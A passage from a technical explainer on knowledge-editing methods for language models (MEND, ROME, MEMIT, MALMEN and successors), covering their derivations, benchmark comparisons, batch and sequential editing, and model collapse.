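| KnowledgeEditor, trained on CounterFact | 99.9% | 95.8% | 6.9% | 18.1 |
| MEND, trained on Wikipedia text | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% | 57.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

Training MEND on CounterFact raised its score on rewordings to ROME's level but destroyed its locality. After an edit, the new object was more probable than the true one on more than 94% of neighbouring prompts. MEND's overall score fell below the unedited model's. The edited models also wrote more repetitively, and Meng and colleagues describe the result of one edit, which moved Liberty Island to Scotland, as complete breakage.

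Meng and colleagues also report the average gap between the probabilities of the two objects, which shows more clearly what went wrong. A positive value below means the new object is more probable.

| New object's average lead, in percentage points | Rewordings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| MEND, trained on Wikipedia text | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 65.6 | 69.9 |
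| ROME | 62.7 | −4.2 |

Both versions of MEND changed the model's predictions for the neighbours about as much as for the rewordings. In the terms of the worked example, the learned rows gave the two kinds of input nearly equal shares of the change. A model with such an edit would favour Glasgow about as strongly when asked about the headquarters of the Turkish Red Crescent as when given a rewording about Gazi University. ROME changed the predictions for the rewordings about as much as the CounterFact-trained MEND did, but barely changed those for the neighbours.

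Results were similar for GPT-J on 2,000 records, although Meng and colleagues tested only the Wikipedia-trained MEND on that model. MEND scored 97.4% on the edit prompts, 53.6% on the rewordings and 53.9% on the neighbours. ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9%.

### How much of the gap is due to the training data

MEND's neighbour score of 5.5% could mean that it can't make local edits, or that nobody had trained it to make them. To make the comparison fair, Meng and colleagues retrained MEND on a 10,000-record subset of CounterFact with the default settings. They describe this training in the appendix to the ROME paper, but don't say which prompts served as the unrelated inputs for the locality loss.

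By default, MEND draws the unrelated input independently of the edit. CounterFact has about 34 relations with an average of 645 records each, so a randomly drawn record would share the edit's relation about one time in 34. If the retraining followed this default, it would seldom have penalized an editor for inserting "Glasgow" into every answer about headquarters.

CounterFact's construction would also have encouraged this shortcut. Its rewordings come from a fixed set of templates for each relation, with only the subject's name changing. A training set of 10,000 records has about 300 for each relation, so the editor would have been trained and tested on much the same templates. An editor that learned to recognise the template and ignore the name would do very well on rewordings and very badly on neighbours, which matches the results.

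KnowledgeEditor's results support this explanation. Its architecture differs from MEND's, but when Meng and colleagues trained it on the same CounterFact records, its neighbour score also fell sharply, from 30.9% to 6.9%. MEND's drop to 5.5% therefore probably reflects the training examples far more than how MEND factors the gradient, and it does not show how well MEND could do with well-chosen locality examples.

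The training data is unlikely to account for the whole gap, though. The Wikipedia-trained MEND was not trained on CounterFact's templates, and it still scored only 37.9% on the neighbours. ROME, which wasn't trained on neighbours either, scored 75.4%. A plausible reason is that the two methods edit at different tokens. ROME takes its key at the last token of the subject's name, where the representations of Gazi University and the Turkish Red Crescent should be fairly different. MEND also adds terms at later tokens, including the end of "is headquartered in", where prompts about the two institutions have more in common. This explanation fits the sweep by Meng and colleagues, in which ROME's edits also lost generality, locality or both when moved to later tokens.

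Retraining MEND with CounterFact's neighbouring prompts as the unrelated inputs would measure the effect of the training data. Then restricting its edits to the subject's last token in a middle layer would measure the effect of the edit's location. Bau Lab publishes weights for the baseline hypernetworks, so others can re-examine the original comparison, but they cannot use those weights to determine how well an editor would do after different training.

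Research on fine-tuning gives some reason to expect an improvement. *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, published in 2025, adds training examples based on the edited fact's relation to improve locality. It reports better generality and locality than earlier fine-tuning editors. But it also updates only a small number of neurons, so the extra examples may not account for all of the gain, and an improvement in fine-tuning may not carry over to MEND.

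Two other features of the 2022 comparison favoured ROME. Meng and colleagues searched for good layers for their fine-tuning baselines and had studied ROME's performance layer by layer, but they ran MEND with its default settings. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts also keep the relation and change the subject, which exposes the fault MEND is most prone to. The neighbourhood score includes no prompts that keep the subject and change the relation, which is where ROME's characteristic fault appears. ROME's 75.4% is therefore good evidence that it spares similar subjects, but a method could get that score and still corrupt much of what the model says about the edited subject. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, that existing locality tests are inadequate.

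As of 2022, ROME was the safer way to change one fact about a named subject, because its protection of neighbouring facts did not depend on having the right training data. MEND was better for edits with no clear subject, or when handling many rewordings mattered most and suitable training data existed. MEND's training data needed to include hard examples of neighbouring facts, which the default procedure did not supply.

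### A comparison on a newer model

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are small and old by current standards. In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) compared MEND and ROME on a newer open model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, though in one passage they refer to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their edits concern household objects. A typical edit changes the use of a butter knife from spreading to tightening screws.

Reddy and Kuo applied 50 edits one after another and then asked five-option multiple-choice questions. ROME scored 0.88 on efficacy, 0.84 on generality and 0.82 on locality, and MEND scored 0.86, 0.81 and 0.78. The locality questions ask about similar objects, such as a chef's knife after an edit to the butter knife. MEND did only slightly worse than ROME on these, although its locality collapsed on CounterFact's neighbours.

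The contrast is hard to interpret. Each of the 50 edits has one question per criterion, so a difference of 0.02 is a single question, and the largest of the three gaps is two questions. It is also unclear what the locality scores measure, because the unedited model scores 0.00 but would have a perfect score if locality were a count of preserved answers.

The generality questions also differ from ordinary rewordings, because the published examples don't mention the edited object. For an edit about a butter knife, one question is "What can I use to tighten a screw?" ROME should have little effect on such a question, because the butter knife's key is absent unless one of the answer options names the knife. ROME's score of 0.84 may therefore be due as much to the multiple-choice format as to the edit.

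## Making thousands of edits at once with MEMIT and MALMEN

An election or a company merger can make hundreds of facts out of date at once, but ROME can insert only one at a time. MEND can add up the weight changes for several edits, but its success rate falls steeply as the batch grows. MEMIT, which extends ROME, and MALMEN, which extends MEND, replace this sum with the solution to a least-squares problem that covers the whole batch.

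### Why separate updates cancel

In a small example, a layer has two inputs and one output, so its weight matrix is a single row. One edit should raise the output for the key $k_1 = (1, 0)$ by 1, and another should lower the output for $k_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ by 1. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8, so they point in similar directions.

The smallest weight change that makes the first edit is $(1, 0)$, and the smallest that makes the second is $(-0.8, -0.6)$. Their sum is $(0.2, -0.6)$, which changes the two outputs by

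$$0.2 \times 1 = 0.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 \times 0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = -0.2.$$

Each update works perfectly alone, but together they produce only a fifth of the intended change, because the first also raises the output for $k_2$ by 0.8 and the second also lowers the output for $k_1$ by 0.8. Tan and colleagues call this the cancellation effect.

Least squares instead finds the row $s$ that minimises the total error, $(s \cdot k_1 - 1)^2 + (s \cdot k_2 + 1)^2$. Here, this row satisfies both edits exactly. The first edit requires $s = (1, b)$, and the second then requires $0.8 + 0.6b = -1$, so $b = -3$ and the row is $(1, -3)$.

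This row is about 3.2 units long, five times the length of the sum. The output for an unrelated input of $(0, 1)$ would shift by $-3$, three times as far as either edited output. A penalty on the row's squared length reduces such side effects. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, the best row is $(0.67, -2)$. Each edited output then shifts by two thirds of the intended amount, and the output for the unrelated input shifts by $-2$.

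For a whole batch, put the keys in the columns of a matrix $K$ and the wanted changes in the columns of $D$. The solution with the penalty is

$$S = D K^\top (K K^\top + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. When the keys have length one, $DK^\top$ is just the sum of the separate updates, and the inverse corrects for the overlap between keys. With more distinct keys than there are entries in a key, no matrix can usually satisfy every edit, and the formula spreads the error among them.

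### MEMIT's update

ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly. With thousands of edits, such constraints would probably conflict or badly damage the model, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains. MEMIT therefore minimises the error on old and new pairs together. Let $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the layer's existing keys and values, and let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and wanted values for the edits. The new matrix $\hat W$ minimises

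$$\|\hat W K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|\hat W K_1 - V_1\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the normal equation,

$$\hat W\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + V_1K_1^\top.$$

Now write $\hat W = W + \Delta$. As in ROME's derivation, the original weights satisfy $WK_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$. Subtracting this leaves

$$\Delta\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top.$$

The columns of $R = V_1 - WK_1$ are the residuals of the edits. With $C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$, the update is

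$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

The term $K_1K_1^\top$ accounts for interference among the edits, and $C_0$ protects the existing keys. Nobody knows exactly which keys the layer has stored, so MEMIT estimates the average of $kk^\top$ from ordinary text, as ROME does, and sets $C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$.

Multiplying the covariance by a constant changes the update in MEMIT but not in ROME, because MEMIT's constant, $\lambda$, sets the weight of old memories relative to new ones. The scaled covariance has the same effect as $\lambda$ average stored keys, each with as much weight as one edit. The default for GPT-J is 15,000, so the old memories have 1.5 times the combined weight of a batch of 10,000 edits, and 15,000 times the weight of a single edit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports a sweep in which raising $\lambda$ steadily improved locality and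 fluency but lowered efficacy and generality. The overall score was best at a $\lambda$ of around 10,000.

For a batch of one, MEMIT's formula gives ROME's weight change scaled down. Instead of the full residual, the edit's own key gets the fraction

$$\frac{s}{1+s}, \qquad s = k_*^\top C_0^{-1} k_*.$$

For keys from ordinary text, the average value of $s$ is the number of entries in a key divided by $\lambda$. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, so this average is about 1.1. A typical key would therefore get roughly half of its residual from one update, and keys for unusual names probably get more. These partial updates may explain why, for small batches, MEMIT's edits carried over to rewordings less well than ROME's but disturbed neighbouring facts slightly less.

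### A target hidden state and six layers

MEMIT makes up for much of this shortfall by editing several layers. To choose them for GPT-J, the MEMIT paper traced 501 facts and compared the average effect of restoring a hidden state with and without the MLPs at the last subject token. The MLPs made a large difference up to layer 8, so MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. In a direct test, editing more layers in this range improved efficacy, generality and locality, while edits to late layers did considerably worse.

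Where ROME searches for a new MLP output, MEMIT searches for a new hidden state at the last of the edited layers. For edit $i$, let $h_i$ be the hidden state at layer 8, at the last token of the subject. MEMIT finds the target $z_i = h_i + \delta_i$ by choosing the addition $\delta_i$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log P_{h_i + \delta_i}\big[o_i \mid x_j + p_i\big],$$

where $o_i$ is the new object, $p_i$ is the edit prompt, and the $x_j$ are random texts placed before it. On GPT-J this takes 25 steps of gradient descent, and MEMIT keeps $\delta_i$ shorter than three quarters of the length of the original hidden state. It finds every target before it changes any weights, so the searches are independent of one another.

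MEMIT then updates the layers from 3 to 8 in order. Before each update it runs the partly edited model again to collect the new keys and measure how far each hidden state at layer 8 still is from its target. The residual for layer $l$ is

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{z_i - h_i}{8 - l + 1}.$$

Layer 3 is assigned a sixth of the distance, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 is assigned the rest. If every layer produced its exact share, each would contribute one sixth of the change. When one layer falls short, the next measurement includes the shortfall. If every layer produced only half of its share and the additions reached layer 8 unaltered, the six layers would still cover 77% of the distance, compared with 50% for a single layer.

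The requests in a batch must not contradict each other. For example, the same batch can't contain one edit that places Gazi University's headquarters in Glasgow and another that places it in Istanbul.

### How MALMEN merges the editor's outputs

MALMEN keeps MEND's editor network, so each token $j$ still yields a weight change $S_j = -\alpha\,\tilde\delta_j\tilde u_j^\top$. Instead of adding these changes together, MALMEN first works out what each one would do to its own token's input $u_j$,

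$$d_j = S_j u_j = -\alpha\,(\tilde u_j^\top u_j)\,\tilde\delta_j,$$

and then looks for a single matrix that has nearly the same effect on all the tokens. With the inputs $u_j$ as the columns of $K$ and the changes $d_j$ as the columns of $D$, the solution is the formula for $S$ in the worked case, and the edited matrix is $W + S$.

The merging step changes what the editor can control. In MEND, the pseudoactivation determines which other inputs an edit affects. In MALMEN, it only scales the change, through the number $\tilde u_j^\top u_j$, and the least-squares formula uses the raw inputs to determine how much the change affects other inputs.

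Tan and colleagues tested the merging step by replacing it with a plain sum. Efficacy fell from 99.7% to 52.2% with 512 zsRE edits to GPT-2, and from 93.0% to 79.1% with 512 FEVER edits to BERT-base. They also measured the gap between the intended and actual change for each token, relative to the intended change. In the worked case, this gap is 0.8 for both keys after summing. On GPT-2, the gap grew with the number of edits under both methods, but it was about a thousand times smaller with least squares.

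MALMEN also uses fewer tokens than MEND. In GPT-J it edits the second MLP matrix in each of the last six blocks and uses only the positions from which the model predicts the answer. On a batch of 8,192 edits, using only these positions instead of every token raised efficacy from 94.0% to 99.7% and cut the time from 7.2 hours to 4.4. Unlike MEMIT, MALMEN updates all its layers together, so an edit to an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, whose updates were computed from the old inputs. Tan and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning works despite having the same flaw.

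### Training in two stages to save memory

The editor has to practise on large batches, and this strains memory. MEND's training joins the editor to the base model and backpropagates through both at once, so it must keep the editor's intermediate values for every token of every edit, in every edited layer. MALMEN splits the calculation:

1. The editor processes the batch without storing its intermediate values, and MALMEN computes the edited weights. The edited model then processes the rewordings and unrelated prompts, a few at a time, while MALMEN adds up the gradient $G$ of the training loss with respect to each edited matrix.
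2. The editor processes the tokens again, a few at a time, now storing its intermediate values, and MALMEN backpropagates through the editor alone.

A formula links the two stages. Because $S = \sum_j d_j u_j^\top (KK^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $d_j$ is

$$G\,(KK^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}u_j.$$

The size of the matrix $G$ doesn't depend on the number of edits, so $G$ can replace the whole base model in the second stage. The editor runs twice, but its gradient is exactly the same as in the joint calculation. Computation still grows in proportion to the number of edits.

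### What the two penalties protect

MEMIT and MALMEN both invert a matrix that adds a penalty to the overlap between the edits' keys. The penalty is $C_0$ in MEMIT and $\lambda I$ in MALMEN. The worked case shows the difference. The table gives four penalties, the last three with the same total weight.

| Penalty matrix | Row | Change for $k_1$ (wanted: 1) | Change for $k_2$ (wanted: −1) | Change for $(0,1)$ |
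|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(1, -3)$ | 1.00 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| $0.1 \times I$, as in MALMEN | $(0.67, -2)$ | 0.67 | −0.67 | −2.00 |
| MEMIT, existing keys along $(1,0)$ | $(0.83, -2.78)$ | 0.83 | −1.00 | −2.78 |
| MEMIT, existing keys along $(0,1)$ | $(0.58, -1.57)$ | 0.58 | −0.48 | −1.57 |

MEMIT can make large changes along $(0,1)$ if the existing keys never point in that direction, and the edits then come out close to what the user wanted. When existing keys do point that way, MEMIT limits the changes to protect them, which makes the edits less accurate. MALMEN's penalty is the same in all directions because it doesn't take into account where the existing keys lie.

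MALMEN instead gets that information from training. Its loss includes the KL divergence on unrelated prompts, and it learns $\lambda$ for each layer along with the editor. As with MEND, the quality of the unrelated prompts in the training set therefore limits the protection.

The penalty in MALMEN also makes the matrix inversion possible. A BERT-base key has 3,072 entries, so 512 edits with one token each don't supply enough keys to make $KK^\top$ invertible. Without the penalty, training stopped with an error on BERT-base, and all the scores on GPT-2 were zero.

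### Ten thousand edits in 2022

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* compared four methods on 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J. The fine-tuning baseline changed one layer and used weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. ROME has no batch form, so it made its edits one after another.

| GPT-J, 10,000 zsRE edits | Edit prompt | Rewordings | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
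| Fine-tuned | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| MEND | 19.4% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| ROME | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

MEND and ROME left the model worse at the edited questions than it was before editing. ROME also made it fail nearly all the unrelated questions it had answered correctly. MEMIT succeeded on almost every edit, and the model's score on the unrelated questions fell by less than half a point.

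CounterFact is a harder test of locality. Fluency in the next table is an entropy measure that drops when a model repeats itself.

| 10,000 CounterFact edits | Edit prompt | Rewordings | Neighbours | Overall | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before editing | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 22.4 | 622 |
| Fine-tuned | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 67.6 | 294 |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 23.1 | 618 |
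| ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 50.3 | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 85.8 | 620 |
| GPT-NeoX before editing | 16.8% | 18.3% | 81.6% | 23.7 | 620 |
| MEMIT on GPT-NeoX | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% | 82.0 | 606 |

ROME's scores are what choosing at random between the old and new objects would give. MEND's neighbourhood score is high only because its 10,000 changes together left the model almost as it was. The fine-tuned model passed most of the probability tests but could no longer write coherent text, a failure that shows up only in the fluency column. MEMIT was clearly the best of the four, though it lowered the score on neighbouring facts by about ten points. It also worked on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

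ROME still did well after 10 edits but began to degrade at 32, while MEND was already declining at 6. MEMIT was not sensitive to mixing two kinds of fact, such as citizenship and official languages, in one batch of up to 700 edits. Every method did worse on some relations, especially which sport an athlete plays.

The MEMIT researchers also tested MEMIT on two practical cases. They inserted the results of the November 2022 United States elections into GPT-J, and the edits succeeded on every edit prompt and 94% of the rewordings. They also inserted the constellations of 289 stars. GPT-J had named the right constellation for 53% of the stars, and MEMIT raised this to 86%, a more modest result than one would expect from the benchmark scores.

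Run times varied even more than scores. On GPT-J, 10,000 edits took MEND 98 seconds, fine-tuning 29 minutes, MEMIT 7.44 hours and ROME 12.29 hours. MEND's time excludes the time spent training its editor. MEMIT spent 6.54 of its 7.44 hours finding the target hidden states one at a time, which could be done in parallel. The weight updates took the other 0.90 hours, much of it spent inverting large matrices.

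### MEND retrained for large batches

Tan and colleagues rightly object that the MEND editor in this comparison was trained to make single edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* confirms that the comparison reused the GPT-J editor from the ROME experiments. An editor trained only on single edits has had no chance to learn how its changes combine.

Tan and colleagues therefore trained MEND on batches and gave efficacy more weight in the training loss. To check their version, they repeated Mitchell and colleagues' test on BART-base. With 125 edits, edit success rose from 0.67 to 0.91, so part of MEND's earlier decline came from its training settings. The changes also reduced locality, as the drop in accuracy on unrelated questions grew from 0.012 to 0.040.

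On GPT-J, MALMEN could make over a hundred times as many zsRE edits as even this stronger MEND at a similar level of performance. It also beat MEMIT on efficacy and generality. With 8,192 edits it reached 99.7% on the edit prompts and 92.8% on the rewordings.

These scores count each token of an answer separately, so a nearly correct answer earns most of the credit. For example, T5-XL edited with MALMEN produced "Murin coronavirus" for "Murine coronavirus" and "Rawurban Noize Records" for "Suburban Noize Records". A user looking for the record label would consider the second answer wrong.

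For 16,384 edits on one A100 GPU, Tan and colleagues report 12.25 hours for MALMEN, including training, and 33.75 hours for MEMIT. MEMIT therefore took 7.4 seconds per edit, compared with 2.7 seconds in its original experiments on an A6000, a cheaper GPU. At the original speed, MEMIT would have needed about 12.2 hours, nearly the same as MALMEN. Neither paper explains the difference, so the claim that MALMEN is nearly three times as fast is weakly supported. MALMEN still has the advantage that, once trained, its editor can make another batch of edits from the same base model without repeating the training.

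### Reading a locality score of 25%

After the 8,192 edits, MALMEN's locality score was 25.1%. The score is accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. GPT-J had not been fine-tuned on such questions and would have answered many of them wrongly before any edit, so the edits did not cause all of the errors.

The score is therefore hard to interpret without the unedited model's accuracy, which the paper does not give. The edits would have lowered GPT-J's accuracy by one point if it had started at 26%, but halved it if it had started at 50%. The unedited GPT-J scored 27.0% on the unrelated questions in the MEMIT experiments, which makes a small loss more likely, but the two sets of experiments may have used different questions or scoring.

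Accuracy also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, so Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, instead check whether each answer stays the same. After they made 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J with MALMEN, only 16.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were unchanged when it wrote them freely. The figure was 81.4% when the test supplied the earlier words of the answer and checked only the next token each time. Free writing is the stricter test because one different token makes the whole answer count as changed, but it is also how people use a model.

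### MEMIT against MALMEN in an outside test

Wan and colleagues also ran both methods on two newer models, Phi-2 with 2.7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The table gives their results for 10,000 edits with freely written answers.

| Base model and test set | Efficacy: MEMIT / MALMEN | Generality: MEMIT / MALMEN | Locality: MEMIT / MALMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, zsRE | 65.9 / 71.8 | 35.7 / 41.5 | 7.1 / 18.2 |
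| GPT-J, zsRE | 88.1 / 96.8 | 62.5 / 59.4 | 20.3 / 16.6 |
| Llama 3, zsRE | 75.7 / 87.2 | 50.9 / 58.0 | 10.5 / 44.7 |
| Phi-2, CounterFact | 78.4 / 92.5 | 33.6 / 19.3 | 2.0 / 1.2 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 95.6 / 100.0 | 54.6 / 26.4 | 26.2 / 13.8 |
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 86.5 / 92.3 | 39.3 / 28.8 | 9.6 / 3.4 |

MALMEN had higher efficacy than MEMIT in all six tests. On CounterFact, however, its edits carried over to fewer rewordings and changed more unrelated answers. As with MEND and ROME, part of the reason may be that MALMEN edits at later tokens than MEMIT, but Wan and colleagues did not test this. Tan and colleagues had tested MALMEN only on zsRE and FEVER, where it looked like the better method.

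Neither method protected unrelated answers well, and the edits also affected broader abilities. After 10,000 zsRE edits, Phi-2's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, fell from 57.0 to 45.2 with MEMIT and to 54.0 with MALMEN. A batch size that MEMIT handled well on GPT-J in 2022 can evidently seriously harm another model.

### Conflicting edits in large batches

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, tried to explain why MEMIT works less well as batches grow. (An earlier, somewhat different version of their method was called NAMET.) After a batch update, the change that each key receives is a mixture of all the batch's residuals, weighted by how the keys overlap. This does little harm if facts with similar keys also have similar residuals, but otherwise the mixture can be far from the change required to store a fact.

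The worked case is extreme because the keys are similar but the wanted changes are opposite. If both edits needed a change of $+1$, the exact row would be $(1, 0.33)$, with a length of about 1.05 instead of 3.2. EAMET aims for this easier situation. It finds the targets one after another, as MEMIT does, but adds loss terms that push each new residual to be as similar to the earlier residuals as its key is to their keys. Many different hidden states can make a model output "Glasgow", so the search can pick one that fits the rest of the batch.

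Conflicts are worst when a batch contains several facts about one subject. MEMIT computes its key from the subject's name alone, so a new headquarters and a new founding date for Gazi University would have the same key but different residuals. A matrix can return only one value for each key, so the least-squares solution returns the average. Dai and colleagues found that on zsRE, earlier methods became less successful as the number of edited facts per subject rose, while EAMET's success stayed stable.

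Dai and colleagues also scored edits more strictly than the MEMIT researchers had. On CounterFact, the new object had to be the model's top answer, even when short random texts came before the prompt. The table shows efficacy after 10,000 edits.

| Base model | CounterFact: MEMIT | CounterFact: EAMET | zsRE: MEMIT | zsRE: EAMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 25.0% | 89.1% | 76.6% | 89.5% |
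| LLaMA 2 13B | 48.0% | 92.9% | 69.2% | 87.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.8% | 93.9% | 78.4% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.1% | 90.5% | 54.1% | 91.0% |
| Falcon 7B | 89.2% | 92.4% | 82.9% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.1% | 89.7% | 57.1% | 87.3% |

MEMIT's efficacy on the same kind of edit ranged from 25% to 94% depending on the base model. EAMET's varied much less, though on CounterFact it was almost no better than MEMIT with LLaMA 3 and Qwen2.5. At 15,000 CounterFact edits, its lead on Qwen2.5 widened to six points. On Falcon, with the same number of edits, it was five points ahead of MEMIT on efficacy but seven points behind on neighbouring facts. MEND scored close to zero on the models Dai and colleagues tested it on, and Tan and colleagues' objection about single-edit training may apply here too.

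The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the method helps. As MEMIT's batches on LLaMA 2 7B grew from 200 to 1,000 edits, efficacy fell from 98.5% to 86.8% and the total mismatch between keys and residuals rose sevenfold, from 79 to 554. But the total was summed over five times as many facts, so the mismatch per fact rose by only about 40%. On DeepSeek 7B, the total at 1,000 edits was slightly higher, at 562, yet efficacy was still 97.8%. Something besides mismatch must account for much of the difference between the models.

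### Testing several batch sizes

An editor's results at one batch size don't reliably predict its results at another. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) recommends testing every editor at several batch sizes and measuring side effects on general tasks at each one. Edit success can start to fall with far fewer than 10,000 edits. In one test in *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025), MEMIT's edit success fell from 90.2% with 100 edits to 78.9% with 300 and 72.2% with 500.

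Some newer methods avoid merging thousands of edits into the same matrices. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) stores the updates in a small neural network and reports better results than other editors for up to 10,000 simultaneous zsRE edits on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Wan and colleagues' own method, MeG, leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds a single neuron to one layer. For each question, one network detects whether the question concerns an edited fact, and if it does, another generates the neuron's weights. In the six tests where MEMIT and MALMEN kept 1% to 45% of unrelated answers unchanged, MeG kept 61% to 91%. Generating the weights adds about 0.03 seconds per question on Phi-2, and the extra networks must stay loaded while the edited model is in use.

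## Making edits one after another

A batch editor needs all of its facts at once, but corrections usually arrive over months. In sequential or lifelong editing, each new round starts from a model whose weights earlier rounds have changed. MEND, ROME, MEMIT and MALMEN all derive their weight changes from measurements or training on an unedited model, and all four tend to fail after enough rounds.

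### How later edits disturb earlier ones

ROME adds one column times one row for each edit. After $T$ edits to the same matrix, the weights are

$$W_T = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t r_t^\top.$$

Edit number $s$ stored its fact under the key $k_s$. The later edits shift the layer's output for that key by

$$\sum_{t>s} (r_t^\top k_s)\,c_t.$$

Suppose that all edits are the same size and that each later edit shifts the output at $k_s$ by 2% of a full edit. If these shifts point in unrelated directions, their combined length grows with the square root of their number, so 1,000 later edits shift the output by about 63% of a full edit. If they all point the same way, the total shift is 20 times a full edit. ROME's covariance matrix gives no special protection to facts a user has already edited.

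ROME's edits don't change the keys at the edited layer, because those keys depend only on what happens before the edited matrix. The covariance therefore remains accurate for that layer however many edits it receives. This isn't true of MEMIT, which edits several layers. A change at layer 3 of GPT-J alters the keys at layers 4 to 8, so statistics from the unedited model describe those keys less accurately as edits accumulate. In both methods, the layers after the edited ones also receive inputs they never received in training. Nishi and colleagues found that even single edits distort the representations of other entities, which suggests how such damage could build up.

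### Why a learned editor goes out of date

MEND trains its editor only on the unedited model. Each edit changes the gradients that the editor receives for later edits, because those gradients depend on the weights of the later layers and on how wrong the model's current answer is. The training loss also does not penalise the editor for undoing an earlier edit.

Outdated training seems to explain only part of the failure, because retraining the editor before each new round of edits does not eliminate it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, tested such retraining with 8,000 zsRE edits in 400 batches of 20. On Llama 3 8B, retraining raised MALMEN's efficacy only from 9.9% to 12.2% and left MEND's at zero. On Gemma 2 9B, it raised MALMEN's from 46.6% to 57.0% and MEND's from zero to 8.8%. The retrained editors were still not trained to preserve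 earlier edits, and they learned from a model that earlier rounds might already have damaged.

### Gradual decline, then collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) measured how damage to a model builds up over successive edits. They drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact records, with no subject repeated within a set, and inserted the facts one by one into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. About every ten edits, they counted how many earlier edits the model had lost and tested the model on four tasks from GLUE, a language benchmark that includes judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases.

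With MEND, the model lost earlier edits almost immediately, and new edits soon stopped working. Constrained fine-tuning continued to insert new facts, but the model retained only a handful of the old ones. ROME lasted longer. Nearly all its new edits succeeded at first, while performance on neighbouring facts, earlier edits and the GLUE tasks slowly declined. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model suddenly lost most of its earlier edits, failed the GLUE tasks and became hard to edit. The edited layer's weights had been moving slowly away from their original values, and the distance jumped at the same point.

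GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 edits with MEMIT, which also made its edits one at a time in this test. The model forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME. GPT-2 XL lost its ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed, and measuring edit success alone would not have shown this.

Gupta and colleagues then tried each edit that had triggered a collapse in ROME as the first edit to a fresh model, and the model still broke. These "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did, and the researchers concluded that these edits were a fundamental limitation of ROME. The same test on MEMIT did not break the model, so MEMIT's collapse depended on the earlier edits.

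### One edit that breaks a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that using ROME to edit the single fact "Twitter was acquired by Elon Musk" into GPT-J made the model write nonsense. They made each CounterFact edit separately and measured the edited model's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. A few edits raised perplexity into the thousands. The 30 worst models performed close to chance on three standard benchmarks. None of the zsRE edits to GPT-J caused such damage, so a researcher who tested only on zsRE would have missed it.

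The usual scores for edits can miss the damage too. One edit to GPT-2 XL, which changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, passed its locality test. But the model's perplexity rose to 6,275, and its accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, was 54.6%, barely above guessing. Another edit, which moved the headquarters of Vanderbilt University to Toronto, failed its locality test, but perplexity was 68 and PIQA accuracy was 70.8%. Yang and colleagues recommend checking perplexity after every edit because running full benchmarks each time would take too long. Perplexity tracked benchmark performance closely enough to reveal a collapse, although it can't show which facts have changed.

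Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the single-edit failures to ROME's code. The published formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout, but the code used the key from the bare prompt, $k_o$, in some places:

$$\Delta_{code} = (v_* - Wk_o)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_o}.$$

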